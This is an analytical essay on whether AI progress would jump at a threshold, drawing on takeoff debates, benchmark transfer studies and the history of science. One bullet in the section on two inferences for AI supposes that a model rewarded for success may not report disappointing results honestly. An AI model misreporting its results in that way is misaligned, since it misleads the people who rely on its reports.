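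Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be of much use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work both papers use, retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and the remaining factor of 2.6 came from changes that work equally well at any size. An AI that discovered excellent algorithms on a fixed stock of chips might therefore have to wait for larger computers to benefit from most of them.

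This evidence comes from a period when computers were growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods and find them. AI's earnings could also pay for more chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect that feedback to be slower than the feedback through algorithms.

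No one knows how far AI researchers could make do with fewer experiments. An attempt to estimate this from past changes in the relative cost of staff and computing power was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure it by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

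## Whether one kind of ability serves every science

The fourth premise of the threshold argument is that an AI able to do one science should have the machinery for the rest, because people do both astrophysics and topology without having evolved a separate faculty for either. If so, an AI that speeds up AI research would probably be useful in biology too. Humans do show that a single kind of brain can produce every known science, but how much this implies for AI depends on what else a system needs to move from one science to another.

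### Three versions of the premise

The premise can mean any of three things:

- **Sufficiency in principle.** The machinery that does one science could do any other, given unlimited time, memory and instruction.
- **Sufficiency with training.** The same machinery can master another science after a realistic amount of study and practice in it.
- **Immediate transfer.** A system that becomes good at one science is at once good at the others.

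People clearly meet the standard of sufficiency with training. An astrophysicist can become a biochemist with the same brain and years of study. Bensinger's definition of STEM-level AGI allows for such training, since it requires the mental machinery for every hard science but not the knowledge.

Training people in one skill does little to improve their other abilities right away. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2017) reviewed studies that trained people in chess, music or working memory and then tested them on other abilities. The benefits were small, and they almost vanished in the better-controlled studies. However, these people already had their general mental abilities, and training only added a skill. An AI that is still acquiring such general abilities might gain much more.

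Even if one kind of ability is enough in principle for every science, it doesn't follow that AI able to do science would arrive in a jump. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had any of these sciences, so a mind can have the necessary ability for a very long time without using it for science.

If one kind of ability is enough for every science once it is trained in each, that can support a jump, but only if the training for many sciences happens together. A person who needs five years to master a field would need a century to master twenty. A language model is trained on the textbooks of all twenty in a single run, so a new method that let it make better use of them could improve its work in every field at the same time. But if each field also requires data that nobody has collected, or practical skills that nobody has written down, AI would master the sciences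 one by one, even though the same ability serves them all.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) makes the stronger claim that a mind either has the full ability to create explanations or lacks it altogether. He thinks people have it, which makes them "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. One person may think faster or remember more than another, but no possible mind could grasp a kind of explanation that people could not.

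In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
2. Minds are physical, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Some program could therefore do whatever a mind does when it understands an explanation.
3. People can carry out any program too, and they can use paper and machines to extend their memory and speed. Nothing that another mind could understand is therefore permanently out of their reach.

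Deutsch also describes a "jump to universality", in which a small change to a system of limited use gives it unlimited range. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for each new word, while an alphabet can spell every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet. If explanation works like this, any AI that could truly do astrophysics would also be capable of biochemistry.

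The third step is open to doubt because people can carry out a program without understanding what it does. A clerk might work through every calculation of a machine that understood quantum physics and learn nothing about physics.

The argument also leaves out speed. A person who does one sum a second would need about 32 million years to match one second's work by a computer that does a million billion sums a second. Both are universal, but only the computer is fast enough to forecast the weather. Deutsch's argument therefore supports the claim that one kind of ability is enough for every science in principle, but it doesn't show that a system which masters one science could master another within a useful time.

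Even if the threshold is sharp, it may be hard to notice when a system crosses it. Suppose an AI becomes universal once its steadily improving memory and reasoning reach a certain minimum. The first universal AI would be barely better than the last one that fell short, and it might be too slow and unreliable to discover anything.

Christiano held a view of this kind. In a passage from his 2018 essay quoted in the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he wrote that developers could probably already build a universal AI, which would learn without help and reach any level of ability given enough time. He said they had not done so because it would be extremely slow and universality did not matter much to performance. If universality ever became very useful, he expected designers to accept lower speed or higher cost to get it early, so it would first appear in weak systems.

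Yudkowsky thought this was quite plausible, but he denied that it implied a slow takeoff. Developers might give the first universal AI a hundred times as much computing power and get something dramatic soon afterwards. That first system might also already be able to write computer code and do precise arithmetic, which our ancestors could not do when they became general thinkers.

The threshold might also be one that can be crossed only once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, treats conceptual understanding as a step from zero to one, which people have already taken. He quotes Hanson, who rejected the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem to have no abstract understanding, whereas people have it. This is a reason to doubt that there is a second such step above the human level, but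 it doesn't show how abruptly AI will reach that level.

### Children, apes and brain cells

Soares's main example of a threshold is one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. Using it as a guide to AI requires knowing what changed.

For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests covered space, quantity and cause and effect. The social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone else intends.

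| Group | Physical tests, share correct | Social tests, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, but about twice as good at learning from others and understanding them. Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special social skills that let them absorb their group's knowledge. A general improvement in intelligence should have raised both scores.

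The result has limits. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children in the social tests. More importantly, the children were toddlers, and human adults reason about the physical world far better than any ape. This may be because their brains keep developing for many years, because other people teach them, or both. The tests could not distinguish between these explanations.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that teaching is important because human brilliance comes mostly from a "cultural brain", the knowledge that communities share and pass down, and much less from individuals' innate intelligence (Harvard Magazine, 2023). Some of his best evidence comes from lost explorers, such as the members of an American expedition that lost its way in the Panamanian jungle in 1854. They were well motivated and had arrived with ample supplies, but without what local people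 had learned over generations, their intelligence was not enough to master the basics of finding food there.

Two other scientists, Holekamp and Miikkulainen, find the cultural intelligence hypothesis of limited use because general intelligence occurs in many animals, and they want an explanation of its evolution that works for all of them. Their objection doesn't cast doubt on the gap between children and apes, but it suggests that human culture may not explain how the underlying mechanisms evolved.

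Counts of brain cells point to a change in quantity. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the human brain and describes it as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Her later estimate for the chimpanzee is about 28 billion neurons, roughly a third of the human number.

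Both sides can use these figures. Someone who expects thresholds can say that three times as much of the same material was enough to turn an ape into a scientist, so AI developers might see a similar change soon after an ordinary increase in scale. Tripling both a language model's parameters and its training text takes about nine times the computing power, and developers have already made increases of that size several times.

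A gradualist can reply that cell counts don't measure how the cells connect, and that our ancestors also acquired language and much else in the roughly six million years since their line split from the chimpanzees'. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Most of these differences probably have no effect, but nobody knows how many of the rest were needed for science. Model size is also a poor match for brain size, because parameters aren't equivalent to neurons.

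### What the leap over chimpanzees implies for AI

Hanson thought humans' gain over chimpanzees came from culture. By Soares and Bensinger's summary, he therefore held that even a superintelligence could not outstrip the rest of humanity. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson regarded the human leap as a one-time gain, made when people became able to accumulate knowledge.

This reading is compatible with the fourth premise. The ability to learn from others is very general, since the same skills let a student learn chemistry from one teacher and economics from another. If Hanson is right, one kind of ability does serve every science, but the power of science built up slowly and came from millions of people.

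It also gives a reason to doubt that AI will repeat the leap. Early humans had little culture to learn from. Better learners built it up, and the richer culture then rewarded still better learning. Language models are trained on an enormous store of human knowledge from the start, and that store does not grow much faster when a model improves, at least until AI contributes a large share of new knowledge. A sudden gain could still come if a model became much better at using the knowledge it was trained on.

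Yudkowsky answered Hanson with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of DeepMind's Go program. It received the rules but no human games, practised against itself, and within days surpassed the version that had beaten one of the world's best players. It did not need what people had learned over centuries of playing Go. But a program can play millions of games inside a computer and learn each result immediately. Chemists have no such simulator for most reactions, so the example is stronger for mathematics than for laboratory science.

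Christiano had a different reply. He accepted that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees very quickly by the standards of evolution, but he thought this says little about a technology that people are deliberately trying to improve:

- Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science, technology or culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years.
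- Evolution cannot look ahead. It favours whatever helps an individual reproduce now, whereas much of the benefit of culture goes to the group and to later generations.
- The skills that evolution rewards can change quickly as a species and its surroundings change. AI developers want useful systems all along.

This explanation of the leap fits his expectation that AI's usefulness, which developers aim for directly, will improve smoothly.

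He added that the more likely this explanation would have seemed in advance, the less the human leap can teach us about intelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that intelligence has large built-in thresholds, and that such thresholds would make the human leap certain. Without them, evolution's different aims might still have produced the leap. If the chance of that was 40 per cent, the leap raises the probability of thresholds from 20 to 38 per cent. If the chance was only 5 per cent, the probability of thresholds rises to 83 per cent.

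Much of the dispute is about which of these figures is closer to the truth. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, Yudkowsky says that theories that explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior probability. His other argument does not depend on what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it cannot have added very many in the time available. Yet humans could build nuclear plants, which require physics, chemistry and metallurgy that none of their ancestors needed. He concludes that the space of possible minds contains places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

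This shows that a general mind can be a small change away from a much less general one, but not that AI developers will reach it by the same path. Yudkowsky conceded that selecting directly for generality should change the path at least somewhat, and that GPT-3 was in some ways more general than an animal at a similar stage, though shallower. But he thought nobody had shown that such shallow systems would transform the economy before somebody found the deeper kind.

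Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asked why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and gave rough probabilities for which explanation matters most:

- **Evolution did not directly select for them (45 per cent).** Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the speaker may lie, so a single talented animal gains little. This is the explanation that fits Christiano's argument best.
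- **They are not much use without other human-level abilities (40 per cent).** Experiments on copying suggest that culture becomes valuable abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it survives for about ten steps on average. At 95 per cent it survives for about 20, and at 99 per cent for about 100.
- **They are too complex to acquire without those abilities (15 per cent).** Once the other abilities are in place, cultural skills may follow quickly.

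The last two explanations imply that a jump could happen even under steady selection, because one ability suddenly becomes valuable or easy to acquire once others are good enough. Ngo's rough guesses make these two together slightly more likely than the explanation that supports Christiano's view.

Ngo also doubted that people would avoid evolution's oversights. Researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early kind in a 1969 book. Developers choose only the broad design of a modern AI, and training determines the details. They may train it on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to science, which would make scientific ability a by-product, as it was in evolution.

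*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a reply to Ngo, accepts that such changes probably existed and asks whether people would fail to find them. Developers have at least one advantage over evolution, because they know human intelligence is possible and can try to copy its features. Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and his own investigation moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

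### How far AI scores move together

AI offers more direct evidence, since researchers can test one system in many subjects. *Benchmark scores are well correlated, even across domains* (Epoch AI, 2025) compared models' results on different tests. The typical correlation was 0.79 between two tests in the same domain, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between tests in different domains. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics tends to be good at programming and science questions too.

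A correlation between models' scores in different sciences doesn't prove that a model uses the same mechanisms for all of them. Among children aged five to twelve, taller children tend to read better because height and reading ability both increase with age. Similarly, newer models tend to have more computing power and more training data in every subject, so their scores would rise together even if each subject relied on a separate part of the network.

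This may not matter for the threshold argument, because many sciences could still advance together if developers improve every subject in each new model. But that would depend on how developers train their models, which could change. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than their general ability would predict at tasks that require a series of actions, and worse at visual tasks and mathematics. One company's choices can evidently shift the balance between subjects somewhat.

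A better test of common machinery is to train a model in one subject and examine it in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics did not show comparable gains elsewhere. The researchers then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse outside mathematics.

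Whether training in one area helps in another also depends on what a model already knows. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on problems in six areas. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily with training in other areas, but performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved meaningfully only with training on the same kind of problem. The first three benefited from other training because the models' original training text already contained a great deal of mathematics, code and science.

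Immediate transfer therefore occurs, but only with some training methods, and it mainly helps in subjects the model has already read about. That favours the threshold argument for most established sciences. But the argument depends on AI founding new sciences, which a model can't have read about. These experiments also used fairly small models and problems with known answers, so they show little about the ability to choose a good problem or design an experiment.

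Models also remain uneven in the basic abilities that research requires. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. A well-educated adult would score ten on each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
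| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

The total score doubled, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero while mathematics rose from four to ten. Later models may have closed some of these gaps. Choosing ten abilities and weighting them equally is also debatable, since a deaf scientist can do excellent research.

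Unevenness of this kind can make a jump more likely. A system that cannot remember what it learned last month will struggle with any long research project, whether in astrophysics or biochemistry. If memory were the last ability it needed and developers suddenly fixed that weakness, its research in every field could improve at once. If they fixed it gradually, or had already worked around it with notes and searchable records, the gain would be spread over a longer time. Weak vision would hold back sciences that rely on images much more than it would hold back pure mathematics, so fixing it would help only some fields.

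### Why AlphaFold doesn't settle the question

AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins but can't do astrophysics. This is consistent with the premise, which is about AI that can do a science, because AlphaFold does only one task within biology. Biologists still decide which protein matters, what its shape might explain and how to check the answer. The standard in Bensinger's essay for MIRI is to match capable people "across all the scientific work humans do in that field".

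Bensinger makes a similar point about AlphaGo, which could consider only positions on a Go board. Reasoning about the physical world involves different problems, such as deciding how much detail to include and which few facts are worth thinking about. He expects developers to build a general reasoner before any narrow system that can do all the work of one hard science, because evolution found general intelligence first.

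AlphaFold's success doesn't confirm the premise either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. AlphaFold 2 used neural networks and attention, a technique, which are also the basis of language models. So the same methods can build tools for very different subjects, but each tool needs suitable data. Many sciences have no collection of solved examples comparable to the protein database.

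Specialised tools do affect how large a jump would be. General AI cannot be the first to automate a task that AlphaFold or a similar program has already taken over. If such tools eventually covered most of the valuable work in most fields, an AI scientist could still arrive suddenly, but it would add less to what people could already do. The premise that one kind of ability serves every science would be in doubt if an AI could do all the work of an astrophysicist but developers failed to build an AI biochemist by the same method, despite comparable data and a serious attempt.

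## How quickly the human sciences appeared

People had the mental ability for science long before they had any sciences, so history offers one test of what happens when a species starts to use that ability. The fifth premise of the threshold argument is that the human sciences all appeared within a few decades or centuries. A few decades is too short by any reckoning, but a few centuries may be right, depending on which sciences one counts and what marks the start of a science.

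### Dating ten sciences

The table gives three possible starting points for each of ten fields. A research tradition is sustained if people keep building on one another's results for generations. The dates are approximate, and historians would dispute several of them.

| Field | Early work | First sustained research tradition | Early professional institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | Babylonian records of Venus, 17th century BC | Mathematical prediction of planetary positions, about 400 BC | Paris Observatory, 1667 |
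| Geometry | Egyptian and Babylonian problems about areas, about 1800 BC | Greek proofs, 5th century BC | Hamburg Mathematical Society, 1690 |
| Optics | Greek theories of vision, 5th century BC | Geometry of light rays, about 300 BC | Optical Society of America, 1916 |
| Mechanics | Greek work on levers, 4th century BC | Mathematical study of motion at Oxford and Paris, 14th century | École Polytechnique, 1794 |
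| Chemistry | Alchemy in Roman Egypt, about AD 300 | Theories of combustion, early 18th century | Chemical Society of London, 1841 |
| Electricity | William Gilbert's experiments, 1600 | Experiments on stored charge, 1740s | Society of Telegraph Engineers, 1871 |
| Geology | Nicolas Steno on layers of rock, 1669 | Study of strata and their causes, late 18th century | Geological Society of London, 1807 |
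| Economics | William Petty's estimates of national income, 1660s | The French physiocrats, 1750s | American Economic Association, 1885 |
| Genetics | Gregor Mendel's paper on peas, 1866 | Breeding experiments, from 1900 | Genetical Society, 1919 |
| Computer science | Charles Babbage's designs, 1830s | Theory of computation, from 1936 | Association for Computing Machinery, 1947 |

The ten fields appeared over about 2,400 years if each is dated by its first sustained tradition. The six without ancient roots appeared over only about 230 years. If the fields are dated by their professional institutions instead, all ten appeared within 280 years, although this ignores the astronomers whom Chinese emperors employed many centuries before the Paris Observatory opened.

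*Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so 2,400 years is 0.8 per cent of the species' history and 280 years is less than 0.1 per cent. Some researchers hold the controversial view that the human brain became fully modern only 40,000 years ago. If they are right, 2,400 years is still only 6 per cent of the time since then, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that technology still made very limited progress for tens of thousands of years.

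The choice of fields exaggerates the clustering somewhat, because the table starts from sciences that exist today and traces them backwards. In *The Scientific Revolution*, Shapin (1996) defends this kind of history as a way to learn how we got here, but warns that it is a poor guide to what people in the past were doing. Astrology is about as old as astronomy, and many people practised both, but the table omits it because scientists later rejected it. If the table included every organised study of nature, their origins would probably be more spread out in time.

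### Two clusters, about 2,000 years apart

In a 1976 essay, the historian Thomas Kuhn divided the physical sciences into two groups. The mathematical sciences, such as astronomy, geometry, optics and the study of balance, developed in antiquity. They needed few instruments and relied mostly on observations anyone could make. The experimental sciences, which he called "Baconian" after the philosopher Francis Bacon, began in the seventeenth century. Their practitioners, many of them amateurs, used instruments to produce effects nobody would otherwise have seen. They collected results long before they had good theories. In Kuhn's account, the two groups stayed largely separate until well into the nineteenth century.

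The experimental sciences also took time to mature. Schuster (2018) writes in *The Pitfalls and Possibilities of Following Koyré* that Kuhn thought electricity, heat and chemistry each acquired a first paradigm at a different point in the eighteenth century. A paradigm is an achievement that researchers in a field share and use as a model for choosing and solving problems. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, treats acquiring one as a sign that a field has matured. By that standard optics matured only with Isaac Newton, since earlier writers never agreed about what light was, but the field would be 2,000 years older if dated by geometrical work on light rays.

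Greek mathematicians and their Babylonian contemporaries developed several sciences between about 500 and 200 BC, and Europeans developed several more after 1600. These two clusters fit the claim that sciences tend to arrive in groups. They fit less well with the claim that one mental breakthrough makes all the sciences possible, because the people who could do geometry and astronomy did not go on to found chemistry or the study of electricity. A defender of the threshold argument can reply that the Greeks had the ability but lacked the air pump and the microscope. That is plausible, but it means that the ability alone was not enough to produce the experimental sciences.

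Schuster thinks Kuhn overlooked natural philosophy, in which early modern thinkers tried to explain matter, causes and the structure of the universe together. Rival systems competed within it, and over about 150 years from 1650 it broke up into something like the modern disciplines. If so, some of the later clustering of new sciences came from one subject dividing into several, which didn't require crossing a separate threshold for each. The division does support the idea that the same mental machinery served them all, since the same people had been working on all of them.

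### What changed in the seventeenth century

Only ten or twelve generations separate 1600 from 1900, too few for the human brain to have evolved much. The sociologist Joseph Ben-David, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Scientific Revolution*, wrote in 1984 that the new kind of scientific activity emerged in a few countries of Western Europe and stayed there for about two hundred years. People elsewhere had the same kind of brain. Whatever set off the change must therefore have been outside the individual mind. Historians and philosophers have proposed several possible causes.

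**New ideas and tools.** The historian David Wootton argues in *The Invention of Science* (2015) that Europeans first had to realize there was new knowledge to find. Scholars had assumed that the ancients already knew everything important. Science News' *Historian puts new spin on scientific revolution* recounts his argument that Columbus's voyage showed that Ptolemy, the greatest ancient geographer, had been wrong about the Earth, which made it easier to doubt his astronomy too. Wootton also stresses printing, the geometry that painters had developed for perspective, and a clearer concept of evidence. He dates the start of the scientific revolution to 1572, when the astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a new star in a sky that scholars believed never changed.

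Wootton accepts Elizabeth Eisenstein's older thesis that printing made the Scientific Revolution possible. Printers could reproduce complex diagrams accurately, and, as the New Statesman explains, researchers could survey everything people had already thought about a problem. But the Chinese had printed books for centuries before Europeans did, so printing was not sufficient. Even in Europe, more than a hundred years passed between Gutenberg's press and Tycho's star.

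**Institutions.** The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), emphasises Europe's market for ideas. Europe had many rival states, so a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another. It also had a single community of scholars who wrote to one another across borders and competed for reputation and patrons. So a good idea could reach the whole continent, and no single authority could suppress it.

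**Rules of argument.** The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), gives most of the credit to what he calls the iron rule. Scientists may believe a theory because it is beautiful or fits their religion, but in their official arguments they may appeal only to observation and experiment. This forces them to do the tedious work of measuring small differences that eventually decide between theories. Strevens thinks the rule took so long to appear because it seems unreasonable. An intelligent person would not naturally ignore philosophical and religious considerations that seem relevant.

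These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for something that another explains poorly. Strevens can explain why brilliant ancient thinkers failed to produce modern science, and Mokyr can explain why a rule that emerged in one place survived and spread. But the conditions changed in the same region over the same few centuries, so it is very hard to tell how much each contributed or whether any one was necessary.

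Shapin doubts that there was one event to explain, and his book opens with the claim that "there was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution". He argues that seventeenth-century Europeans studied nature through many different practices, that each practice changed in its own way, and that much of what they did continued medieval work. Historians who had settled on one revolution soon had to add "delayed" revolutions in chemistry and biology. Even most educated people of the time did not believe what the leading experimenters believed. But Shapin accepts that many leading figures set out to change how people gained knowledge of nature.

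Astronomy, the standard example of a revolution, also looks gradual up close. Schuster describes Copernicus as almost entirely an astronomer in Ptolemy's tradition. From about 1590 to 1630, the most successful system was Tycho's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Kepler and Galileo each defended a different modified version of Copernicus's system. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, 144 years after Copernicus's book.

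Times Higher Education's *Let there be Newton* calls it beyond question that, however much continuity there was, knowledge of the natural world grew at an unprecedented rate between 1600 and 1700. The fifth premise can survive without a single dramatic event, but it then becomes a claim about rapid growth over centuries, which is weaker evidence for a single jump.

### How much of the clustering population explains

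Some of the clustering may need no special trigger. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that the cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people will use it. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas. He combines this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology lets more people survive and does not make them richer. The argument has three steps:

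1. The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.
2. Better technology can feed more people, so population grows along with technology.
3. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself.

In this model, each doubling of population takes half as long as the last. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250 and so on. If a new science begins at the end of each doubling, the first five sciences take about 1,940 years to appear and the next five take about 60. Someone looking back would see that the last five appeared within a lifetime, although the same smooth process produced all ten.

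The population record fits the model fairly well until recent decades. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year until 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 per cent a year.

The sciences look much less bunched if one counts person-years instead of years, because so many people have lived recently. A person-year is one year of one person's life. Kremer's population estimates, with steady growth assumed between his dates, give the following shares of the person-years lived from 300,000 BC to 1950.

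| Period | Share of the time | Share of person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC to 500 BC | 99.2% | 46% |
| 500 BC to 1600 | 0.7% | 32% |
| 1600 to 1950 | 0.1% | 22% |

All ten sustained traditions in the first table began after 500 BC. The period from then to 1950 makes up less than 1 per cent of the time humans had existed by 1950, but more than half of all the human life lived. The early population figures are little better than guesses, but even if the true numbers before 500 BC were twice as high as estimated, the later period would still account for about 40 per cent of the life lived.

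Population alone still does not explain the pattern. If each science had been equally likely to begin in any person-year, the chance that all ten would begin after 500 BC would be about 0.2 per cent. This calculation treats the sciences as independent, but many of them depend on writing and mathematics. Kremer's model allows for some of this dependence, because in it technology accumulates and lets a larger population survive. Population also does not explain where the change happened. China had about 160 million people in 1600, more than all of Europe, yet the experimental sciences developed in Europe.

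Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and should have progressed faster. When Europeans reached the Americas about 11,500 years later, the four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The chance of that match arising at random is 1 in 24. The Tasmanians, who numbered a few thousand, had even lost the ability to make bone tools. Four regions make a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as population.

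Later research on cumulative culture, the knowledge that people inherit and add to, has looked for the same effect on a smaller scale. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that the wider evidence does not support population size as a general explanation for changes in technology. Whichever side is right about the strength of the effect, people with the same innate ability can have very different technology.

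The strongest sign of more than steady acceleration comes around 1800. A test of Kremer's full series shows no clear break at the Industrial Revolution, but one can appear if the series ends in 1960. He suggests that society may have become better at producing research, or that people may have discovered a group of related inventions together. The second possibility is close to what the threshold argument predicts, although the statistical evidence for any break is weak.

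World output adds little independent evidence. DeLong (1998) estimated output for periods without income records from a relation between income per head and population growth, so his figures for those periods can't confirm the population record. Hanson (2000) used DeLong's series but described it as a sequence of separate growth modes, with fairly quick changes from one to the next. With so few reliable early figures, the same history can fit either one accelerating curve or a handful of jumps.

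### Two inferences for AI

The clustering of the human sciences can support opposite forecasts about AI. A sceptic can point out that people had the ability to do science long before they produced one. An AI might likewise have all the mental abilities science requires and still discover little until it had the right data, instruments and collaborators. If these conditions arrived at different times in different fields, AI would become productive in one science after another.

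Someone who expects a jump can answer that people have already met these conditions for AI. A language model trains on the scientific literature. Laboratories, journals and funding bodies exist, and nobody has to reinvent the experiment or the concept of evidence. On this view, the long human delay applies only to the first species to do science, and an AI that reached the same level of ability could start contributing to many fields at once.

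Which inference is better depends largely on what caused the human delay:

- **If people lacked accessible knowledge**, the delay should mostly vanish, because developers can give a model more text than any scholar could read. This covers the part of Wootton's explanation that concerns printing.
- **If there were too few people**, AI has a possible substitute, since a developer can run many copies of one model. But Kremer's argument assumes that more people bring more independent chances of a good idea. A million copies with the same training may try the same few ideas and make the same mistakes.
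- **If they lacked norms of evidence**, the answer is uncertain. A model can learn from papers how scientists report an experiment. That doesn't ensure that it will report a disappointing result honestly when its training has rewarded success. Strevens's rule also works through a community whose members check one another.
- **If they lacked instruments**, much of the delay could remain. An AI can use an existing telescope, but it has to compete for observing time, and a question that needs a new kind of telescope must wait until somebody builds one.

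Institutions can delay progress even when everything else is in place. When Mendel published his work on peas in 1866, Europe had printing, scientific societies and a strong experimental tradition, but hardly anyone built on his results until 1900. If an AI founds a science, people may neglect it too, but other AI systems could develop it without them.

The inheritance also helps less with new sciences, which may need their own equipment and methods of measurement. Kuhn's division suggests that AI's effects might come in more than one wave, first in fields that depend mainly on reasoning and later in those that need new experiments, though each wave could still be abrupt.

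Evidence from AI could favour one inference over the other. If successive systems became able to do original work in mathematical and experimental fields at about the same time, without new datasets or laboratories, that would suggest the delay has largely vanished. If they advanced first in fields with large public datasets and quick ways to check results, and in other fields only after people supplied both, outside conditions would still be limiting how fast AI advances in each field.

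Human history fits both inferences equally well, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Both rest on the same account of what happened to people, but they differ on whether AI already has what people once lacked. The ten fields are also not ten separate tests, because their founders shared books, instruments and often teachers, and once modern science had spread around the world from Europe, no other society could develop it independently.

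Human history is only one case, but it shows that many sciences can appear within a few centuries without any change in the mind. It gives little guidance about how long the process would take with AI, because the human pace depended on how long people took to train, how quickly letters and books travelled, and how many people could afford to study. Most of these limits would be very different for a machine.

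## Whether many thresholds would be crossed together

The last step of the threshold argument is that an AI would reach many thresholds at about the same time. This does not follow just from there being many thresholds, or from the fact that one kind of mind can do every science. People had such minds and still founded the sciences over centuries.

### A hundred abilities

Suppose that scientific work requires 100 abilities, that an AI either has or lacks each one, and that each adds the same amount to its power. If the AI gains them evenly over ten years, its power rises steadily, by 10 per cent of its final value each year, even though each ability arrives in a jump.

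Now suppose that 80 of the abilities depend on one missing component, such as a reliable long-term memory, and that everything else they need is ready. The AI gains the other 20 at two a year. If developers find the component at the end of the sixth year, the AI goes from 12 abilities to 92 at once.

The 80 abilities would probably also depend on other things that take time to assemble, such as data and instruments. If these become ready for eight more abilities each year, the size of the jump depends on when the component arrives.

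| Component arrives at the end of | Abilities before | Gained at once | Abilities after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Year 6 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Year 9 | 18 | 72 | 90 |

A component that many abilities share causes only a small jump if it arrives early, because most of those abilities still need other missing components. Most of the abilities arrive together only if the shared component is among the last to arrive.

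A shared cause doesn't produce a jump if it grows gradually and the thresholds are far apart. Computing power contributes to nearly every ability, which is one reason benchmark scores in different subjects rise together. But if the 100 abilities appear at very different amounts of computing power, an AI will gain them one by one as computing power grows steadily. It will gain them together only if their thresholds are close together or the shared cause is something an AI either has or lacks.

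### DeepMind's case for smooth progress

Shah and colleagues give a general reason to expect approximate continuity, the smooth relation between inputs and ability that DeepMind's safety plan assumes. Thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into improving AI, and an effort of that size divides into many subproblems. A jump in one of them will often not cause a jump in the whole:

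- If progress depends on solving all the subproblems, the unsolved ones hold back the rest.
- If progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another, the total is a sum of many contributions, and their ups and downs partly cancel out.
- Researchers try the easiest ideas first, so it becomes harder to find a single insight that produces a large jump even within one subproblem.

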